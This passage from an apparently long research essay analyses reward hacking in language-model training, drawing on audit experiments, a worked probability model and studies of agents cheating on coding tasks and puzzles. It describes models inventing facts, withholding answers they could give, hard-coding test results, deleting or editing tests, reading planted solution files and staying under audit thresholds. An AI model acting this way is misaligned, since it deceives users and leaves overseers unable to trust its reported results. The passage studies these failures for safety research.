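The clearest case of neglect is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, responses that adopted it got about the same proxy score as responses that did not, but their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 lower. The proxy gave correctness no weight, so it greatly overrated sycophantic answers. Training did not make the models noticeably more sycophantic, because agreeing with the user earned no more reward than disagreeing. Wordiness, which the survey by Wang and colleagues puts in the same class as sycophancy, did earn extra reward, and it increased with training.

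Sycophancy also shows that rent does not measure manipulation alone. Both scores are zero for the average starting answer, which is correct some of the time. A wrong answer lowers the gold score but doesn't change the proxy score, so neglecting accuracy also creates a gap between them.

Invented detail is different because it can raise the proxy score. Among answers from the starting models, the Qwen proxy scored invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 higher than honest uncertainty, while the gold models scored them about 1 lower. Describing the provisions of a law that does not exist raises the measure and is worse than useless to the user. This is better described as manipulation, with the grader left intact, than as misweighting of specificity. Specificity is valuable when the details are true, but the model can supply details about a nonexistent law only by inventing them, so this action has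 none of that value.

The models already invented details in 83 and 95 per cent of cases before training, so the rate of 97 to 100 per cent afterwards overstates what training did. The training prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist, so most of the increase probably carried over from training on ordinary questions.

The Llama reward model changed behaviour far more. Models trained on it mostly stopped answering factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer, which Wang, Du and colleagues describe as a display of diligence. The Qwen policy's correct answers fell by 20 points, but its wrong answers fell by 37, and some users would prefer that result. Deflection is therefore misweighting when the model doesn't know the answer and closer to manipulation when it does. The Llama policy's correct answers fell from 35 per cent to 2, so it was clearly withholding answers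 it could have given.

Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that models learn whatever their reward model scores highly, but one result fits this less well. The Llama proxy scored invention 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty on the starting answers of one of the two policies, evidently Llama, yet that policy's rate of invention fell from 95 to 30 per cent. Deflection may have scored higher than either, which a comparison of only two kinds of answer would not show.

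### Audits during training

A developer who can't afford to run the gold models on every answer might audit a few answers with them. Wang, Du and colleagues tried this with the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy. Each audited answer received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a penalty for any rent above a tolerance. Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 3 and a gold score of 1.5, and the tolerance is 1. Its rent is 1.5, which is 0.5 above the tolerance. A penalty of 5 per unit leaves a reward of 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, and a penalty of 50 per unit leaves −23.5.

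Three of the audit schemes had the same expected fine, so under the economist Gary Becker's model of crime they should deter equally well. Because the gold score was now part of the reward, two language models from another family judged the outcome by comparing each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Scheme | Answers audited | Fine per unit | Judges prefer the trained model | Capture index |
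|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | none | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | none | 75.7% | −0.26 |
| Length penalty, no audits | 0 | none | 60.4% | 0.60 |
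| Lower score of two proxies, no audits | 0 | none | 61.4% | 0.22 |

Even without audits, training on the flawed proxy produced better answers than not training at all. Frequent mild audits improved the answers further, while rare severe ones barely helped. Most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2 to 5 per cent. Raising it to 20 per cent added little, so the advantage of frequent audits may not keep growing. The rare audits also halved the capture index without clearly improving the answers, because the index falls whenever unbacked reward shrinks, even if the answers don't improve.

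The size of each fine mattered even though a model in training is not risk-averse, probably because a few enormous fines dominated the updates in which they occurred. The training method did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. The more common method does, and it might produce different results.

Targeted audits checked an answer when the Qwen proxy scored it much higher than the Llama proxy did. They gave the best result of any partial scheme but used more audits than planned, because the two proxies' scores diverged more as training went on. Per thousand audits, random audits raised the judges' preference by 0.28 percentage points and targeted audits raised it by 0.26.

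A fixed audit threshold creates an incentive to stay just below it, much as taxpayers sometimes report incomes just below the level at which a higher tax rate begins. Under targeted audits, 3.7 per cent more answers fell just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, which includes zero, so this is only tentative evidence of evasion.

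The length penalty made answers shorter but also worse. It reduced length but left the proxy's other errors in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* likewise found that correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and might worsen it.

### A standard of quality that is itself a model

The policies in the rent-seeking study are tiny by current standards, and a larger model might find tricks that these could not. The study also measures quality with two gold models from the same series, and the proxies learned from their labels. If both gold models overvalue a confident tone, for example, the study counts the reward for that tone as real quality. Language-model judges agreed with the gold score on about 86 per cent of test pairs, but no people rated the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledged a similar gap between their gold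 model and what people want.

Studies that use rubrics, the lists of criteria that a language-model judge checks, have trained larger models and used more varied judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with a weaker judge and regularly regraded them with a stronger one on questions from other datasets. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 per cent and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The rent-seeking study found a plateau rather than a decline, perhaps because its test questions were more like those used in training.

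Yang and colleagues suspected that the model was learning stock phrases and layouts to satisfy criteria that recur in every rubric, such as "well-organized", so they left out a random part of each rubric at every training step. This reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points, so most of it remained. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the judge known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which made causes easier to isolate and let them identify when a model started to exploit a bias.

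A rubric can also give criteria the wrong weights, even if the judge applies each one correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care and 1 point for each of five minor details. An answer that includes all five details but leaves out the emergency advice scores 5, one point more than an answer with only that advice.

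*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates false credit from missing criteria most clearly. When the training judge began giving a model credit for a criterion, three stronger judges checked whether the model deserved it. With a weak training judge, the share of these new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on science prompts. The most common error was giving credit when a criterion required two things and the response met only one. With a strong training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow.

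The strong judge did not solve the problem of neglect. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This counts as neglect because the rubric scores were largely right about what the rubric listed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the criteria behind the gains were mostly about whether an answer mentioned something, and that the gains came with longer answers containing more claims. An added claim can meet another criterion, but it can also be wrong, and these rubrics mostly did not penalize errors.

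## When manipulation displaces honest work

Training can replace a model's honest work with manipulation, even though the model has no aversion to effort. This requires only that the model sometimes tries manipulation and that manipulation scores higher on average than honest attempts.

### A worked update

Suppose a model either hacks a coding problem or tries to solve it. An idealized round of training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e^r, where r is its average reward, then rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1. Hacking starts at 2 per cent of attempts and always earns a reward of 1. The other 98 per cent are honest, and a fifth of these succeed, so their average reward is 0.2.

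The first update gives hacking a weight of 0.02 × e¹ = 0.054 and honest work a weight of 0.98 × e^0.2 = 1.197. After rescaling, hacking makes up 4.3 per cent of attempts. Each further update multiplies the ratio of hacking to honest work by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and after five updates most attempts are hacks. By then the average score has risen from 0.22 to 0.62, but the share of attempts that solve the problem has fallen from 19.6 to 9.5 per cent.

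Honest attempts outnumber hacks 49 to 1 at the start, so if honest attempts succeed with probability s, hacks become the majority after ln(49)/(1 − s) updates.

| Honest success rate | Growth in the ratio per update | Updates until hacking is the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.72 | 4 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.65 | 8 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 78 |

Only the comparison between rows matters, since a real update may be much smaller than this one. In the earlier `median` example, rewarding the tests left the ratio of general repairs to hard-coded answers at four to one. In that calculation, training could single out successful repairs as a behaviour. Here, honest work is one behaviour that sometimes fails, and training cannot select only the attempts that will succeed.

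In practice, training usually improves honest work too. If the gap between hacking and honest success started at 0.8 and halved with every update, hacking would level off at about 9 per cent rather than take over. It would not shrink, though, because nothing in this update penalizes it.

If the grader catches a share d of hacks and gives them no points, the average reward for a hack is 1 − d, and hacks spread only if this is more than the honest success rate, s. A developer whose model solves 95 per cent of problems honestly therefore needs to catch just over 5 per cent of hacks to make them decline, but more than 80 per cent if the model solves only 20 per cent honestly.

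### The role of exploration

Training can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries, but once the model tries it, the hack's starting rate has only a modest effect on how quickly it takes over. With honest success at 20 per cent, a hack that starts at 2 per cent becomes the majority after 5 updates, while one that starts at 0.02 per cent takes 11.

In practice, training learns from sampled attempts, so it can reinforce a rare hack only if the hack appears in the sample. If one attempt in a thousand is a hack, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 6.2 per cent chance. How strongly training reinforces the hack then depends on the other attempts in the group. With the common method that divides by the group's standard deviation, one successful hack among eight attempts counts for +2.6 if the other seven fail, but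 only +0.4 if six of them succeed.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when hacking starts in 325 training runs on programming problems, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one version of the task, the prompt said that a function, `run_tests()`, would evaluate the solution but didn't show it, so the model could write the function itself. In the other, the model could hard-code the answers to visible example tests. They define the start of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

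Hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, as would be expected if the model finds rare hacks by chance. It also began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering concentrates the hard problems late in training, and that correct attempts at those problems are rare and compete only weakly with hacks the model has already found.

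A higher initial hacking rate did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. The worked update allows for this, since a model that hacks more at first may also solve more problems. But it leaves out the fact that hacking on one problem can spread to others, which the runs showed to be important. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks correct, hacking and other attempts for each problem and learns from a few small runs how each outcome affects the rest. Its median prediction of the onset was off by 11 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the same training plan.

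The simulator also helped to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, these orderings delayed the onset of the takeover by 97 per cent on average, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it. The new orderings did not fix the flaw in the grader that caused the takeover.

### Why neglect needs something more

The same update does not produce neglect. If tidy and tangled repairs of `median` pass equally often, the update multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. A model that wrote tidy code before training would keep writing it.

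Neglect can grow if tidiness uses up something scarce. Suppose comments count toward a length limit and so lower the pass rate by one percentage point. The ratio of tangled to tidy code then grows by a factor of e^0.01 per update and doubles in about 70 updates. Neglect can also grow if unrewarded habits decay, for instance as a side effect of other changes made in training. The update has no term for this, so the speed of the decay, if any, has to be measured experimentally.

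### Three predictions, and two effects of capability

According to this account, manipulation should be more common when a task is hard or impossible and when the model's tools give it access to the grader. These predictions are about training, but most experiments test models that have already been trained. The predictions also apply to trained models if a model has learned to recognize the kind of task on which its honest attempts used to fail, or if it can work out during an attempt that an honest solution is unlikely to pass.

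A more capable model is more likely to succeed honestly, but also more likely to think of a hack and carry it out. A stronger model could therefore start with far more hacks than a weaker one while also solving far more problems.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks at the start | 0.1% | 5% |
| Honest success on a hard problem | 20% | 80% |
| Updates until hacking is the majority, hard problem | 9 | 15 |
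| Updates until hacking is the majority, impossible problem | 7 | 3 |

The stronger model turns to hacking later than the weaker one on the problem it can usually solve, but sooner on the problem neither can solve. Which model has the higher hacking rate can therefore depend on which tasks the comparison includes.

### Wang and Huang's capability threshold

Wang and Huang proved that incomplete evaluation leads to neglect. They also offer two conjectures about agents that can weaken the evaluation. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent takes the evaluation as given and moves effort from unmeasured to measured qualities. In the Campbell regime, it spends part of its budget on making its output harder to assess. (Campbell, like Goodhart, wrote about measures that degrade under pressure.)

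They first assume that as an agent becomes more capable, evaluation covers no more of its work, and perhaps less, because capable agents produce longer and more intricate output. This is plausible for a long chain of tool calls, but a better programmer may write a shorter function that is easier to check. They then let the agent spend m units of its budget, B, on reducing the evaluation's coverage from K₀ to K₀ − h(m), which leaves B − m for real work.

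Their first conjecture is that the agent spends nothing on manipulation until its capability, which they equate with its budget, reaches a threshold, B*. When the budget is tiny, the first units of real work return more than manipulation would. As the budget grows, the returns to real work diminish while the return from manipulation is supposed to rise, until the two are equal.

This argument shows that a crossing exists if its assumptions hold, but not that there is only one. Wang and Huang acknowledge that a complete proof would have to show that the net benefit of manipulation changes in only one direction as the budget grows. Otherwise an agent might start manipulating, stop at a higher capability and start again at a still higher one.

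The second conjecture is that there is a capability trap, a range just above B* where a more capable agent is worth less to the principal. A simplified example shows what such a trap requires. Suppose that spending e units of budget on real work yields √e in both value and score, and that manipulation adds points directly to the score instead of reducing coverage.

| Budget | True value if each unit of manipulation adds ¼ point | True value if each unit adds B/16 points |
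|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.5 |

The threshold is a budget of 4 in both cases. If the payoff from manipulation is constant, the agent puts every unit above 4 into manipulation, and true value levels off. True value falls only if manipulation becomes more rewarding as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent then also takes resources away from work it was already doing.

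Weak models already special-case tests, which is a serious objection to the threshold. The models that learned to hack in Deng and colleagues' runs were tiny by current standards, and Hu and colleagues saw training amplify hacks in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The conjecture assumes that the first units of real work always increase reward a lot, but they add almost nothing on a problem that a weak model can't solve. Hard-coding an answer also takes less computation than solving the problem, so a model can do it without having compute to spare.

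Even if special-casing lies outside Wang and Huang's Campbell regime, it doesn't fit their Goodhart regime, because it doesn't shift effort towards any real quality. If there is a threshold for special-casing, it probably depends on how hard the task is for the model, so the same model could be above it on one problem and below it on another.

### Dividing fixed capacity between two uses

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also models an agent with a limited budget. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers firms that give an AI agent a fixed computing capacity, A. It puts a units into useful services and diverts b units to an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the intended work. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score from the unauthorized task, and chooses b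 to maximize

m·Π(A − b) + ψ·log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is profit, m is the share of it that people expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss, and ψ and b₀ determine how much the agent values the proxy score. If it diverts anything, it stops when another unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the proxy score:

m·Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

For example, suppose profit is 2√a, ψ is 1, b₀ is 2 and there is no risk of a common loss. An agent with up to 4 units of capacity diverts nothing, and one with 10 units diverts 1. Wang and Huang conjecture a similar threshold, but this one follows from diminishing returns to useful work alone. If the risk of a common loss then reduces expected profit by a fifth, the agent with 10 units diverts 1.6 instead, because the risk doesn't reduce the proxy score.

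This example holds wages fixed, but Pinter mainly studies how prices respond. When agents throughout the economy divert capacity, firms have fewer AI services for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI services more profitable at the margin, which discourages further diversion. However, diversion also raises the probability of a common loss, which makes useful work less attractive. This second effect can be strong enough to allow two stable outcomes, one with low diversion and one with high.

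Training has no comparable price, since a grader doesn't reward honest solutions more when they become scarce. The update in the worked example also tends towards one behaviour, while Pinter's agent usually settles on a mixture because both uses of capacity have diminishing returns. And his agent's useful work never becomes harder to do, so his model does little to explain why the same AI system hacks one task and not another.

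Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly low diversion. He presents this exercise as exploratory. It is weak evidence because the models were in effect estimating their own misalignment.

### Harder tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closest to a clean test of how difficulty affects cheating. Each step has a standard and a hard version with the same opportunities to cheat. The hard version has more data, decoys and tighter limits on time and memory. None of the 13 models cheated less on the hard versions, and the overall increase was statistically significant. Some increases were tiny, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0 to 1.8 per cent, taken alone, could be due to chance.

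Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in the word game Wordle and two puzzles. An agent could read a file that contained the solution or exploit a bug in the game's source code. They tested five models at five levels of difficulty, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. The hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty in most combinations of model and game. They acknowledge that an agent might open the solution file out of curiosity, but that would not explain why it did so more often in harder games.

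In Hu and colleagues' study, hacks also spread differently on hard tasks. Each agent in a chain received k passing submissions from the agent before it. When hacks are rare, their share among passing submissions grows at each step by a factor of

R = kθ/u

where θ is the chance that an agent copies the hack after seeing one hacked example among the k, and u is its honest success rate. With five examples and a 10 per cent chance of copying, R is 0.63 if honest attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, so the hack dies out. At 40 per cent, R is 1.25 and the hack spreads. No training takes place along the chain, but honest success has the same effect as in the worked update, because it dilutes the hacks. In the experiments, hacks generally became diluted on the full set of tasks, but they persisted in several chains on tasks that an agent solved no more than half the time.

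Other evidence on difficulty is harder to interpret. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that tasks at the edge of what eight models could solve tended to be hacked by more of those models. It identified these tasks by how much their rewards varied, but successful hacks could themselves increase that variation. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that METR found hacks in 0.7 per cent of runs on its general tasks and over 30 per cent on research engineering, but the two sets of tasks differ in more than difficulty. In *SysAdmin* (2026), GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the test script. This example illustrates the pattern but does not show how common it is.

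*SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap it uses to measure reward hacking grows with the size of the program an agent has to write. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The paper attributes this growth more to the increasing number of ways the parts have to work together than to the difficulty of individual parts. This explanation is closer to Wang and Huang's argument about combinations of tools than to the worked update.

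In *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, models hacked less on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems, and the highest rate on LeetCode was 14 per cent. The paper suggests that the harder problems also made hacks more difficult to carry out. If so, the prediction that difficulty increases manipulation should hold only when difficulty hinders honest work more than it hinders the hack. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* meets this condition by design, but a comparison of two different sets of problems may not.

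### Access to the grader

As expected, models hack less when the hack is harder to reach. Roth and colleagues found this when they obstructed access to a planted hack, for instance by burying the solution among other files or encrypting it. According to *Every Model Cheats*, protecting the environment in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reduced exploits by 88 per cent.

But access alone does not lead to a hack. Across Roth and colleagues' twelve models, which could reach all three of these targets, the average hacking rate was 35 per cent for the bugs in the source code, 13 per cent for the solution files and 4 per cent for a file that let an agent insert text into its opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never read a solution file but exploited a bug in 28 per cent of its trials, so how often a model uses one kind of hack is a poor guide to how often it will use another.

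Models also need time to find a hack. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often played several games before they first cheated. After that, they almost always cheated again. The models were not updated between games, so they learned this within the conversation, but the pattern was the same, with slow discovery followed by rapid repetition.

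### More capable models

Researchers have found mixed results, as one would expect if capability has two opposite effects. *SpecBench* reports smaller gaps for stronger models, though never zero. *EvilGenie* found that hacking declined as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but that o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than other models on the problems with defective tests. This roughly matches the table above, where capability helps on problems a model can solve and makes matters worse on those it can't.

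*LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) gave models a quiz and forbade them to cheat. The weaker o4-mini tried to cheat 23 times and succeeded 3 times, while o3 tried 4 times and succeeded twice. The numbers are small, but o4-mini was more inclined to cheat and less able to do it. Among Google's models, however, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cheated only once.

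The type of training may matter more than general ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of hacking by 32 to 170 per cent. This is consistent with reward amplifying hacks, although reasoning models may also be better at finding them.

A model's earlier training also affects whether reinforcement learning has any hacking behaviour to amplify. In *Countdown-Code*, one model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while another needed fine-tuning to introduce the behaviour first.

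### Pressure, auditors and a single sentence

Criminologists have theories of why people break rules when their goals are blocked. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) applied some of these theories to coding agents. According to strain theory, failure and harsh treatment push people towards illegitimate means. According to routine activity theory, a capable guardian deters people from breaking rules.

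The agents worked on 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. In one task, a function had to recognize palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject a sentence that was a palindrome by that rule. The instructions said to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. Some agents also read that they had failed repeatedly or faced shutdown, and half read that a human auditor would review every change. Ozer and Nti count an episode as cheating if the agent edited the tests or made its code pass the contradictory test.

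| Model | Cheated, of 120 episodes | Rate without auditor | Rate with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 83 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 120 | 100% | 100% |

These tasks were easy to solve but impossible to pass honestly, and five of the seven models cheated in most episodes, as the worked update would suggest. The other two, both Claude models, reported the wrong test in 238 of 240 episodes, so a finished model won't necessarily cheat when it can't pass honestly. Their training may have penalized such hacks or rewarded honest reports, but the experiment can't show which.

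Ozer and Nti registered their main predictions in advance. Pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76 and the auditor multiplied them by 0.60, but neither effect remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses. After seeing the data, they also analysed the three original models that cheated. Repeated failure raised these models' cheating rate from 68 to 86 per cent, while the threat of shutdown left it at 67 per cent. This may mean that a history of failure leads a model to expect honest work to fail again, but the unplanned analysis needs repeating.

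The threat had little effect, which agrees with Roth and colleagues' results. In their study, telling agents that their existence depended on winning made little difference to most models, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater stress.

Ozer and Nti then added an instruction that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and report it. None of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes, whereas five of them had cheated in 88 per cent of comparable earlier episodes. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from an unclear instruction about what counted as success. But in about a third of the cheating episodes, the agents described their approach in their reasoning as a hack, hard-coding or cheating, so they were not simply confused.

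Instructions have worked less well in other studies. Roth and colleagues' agents cheated less when the prompt forbade hacking, but none of the prompts stopped it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* likewise found that prohibitions, or permission to give up, reduced hacking without ending it. Ozer and Nti's sentence, unlike a prohibition alone, gave the agent an approved way to respond, as the reporting tool did in the escalation study.

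During training, rewards can also work against an instruction. Hu and colleagues trained models with system prompts that described three hacks and, in some cases, prohibited them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, because the grader kept rewarding every hack that passed.
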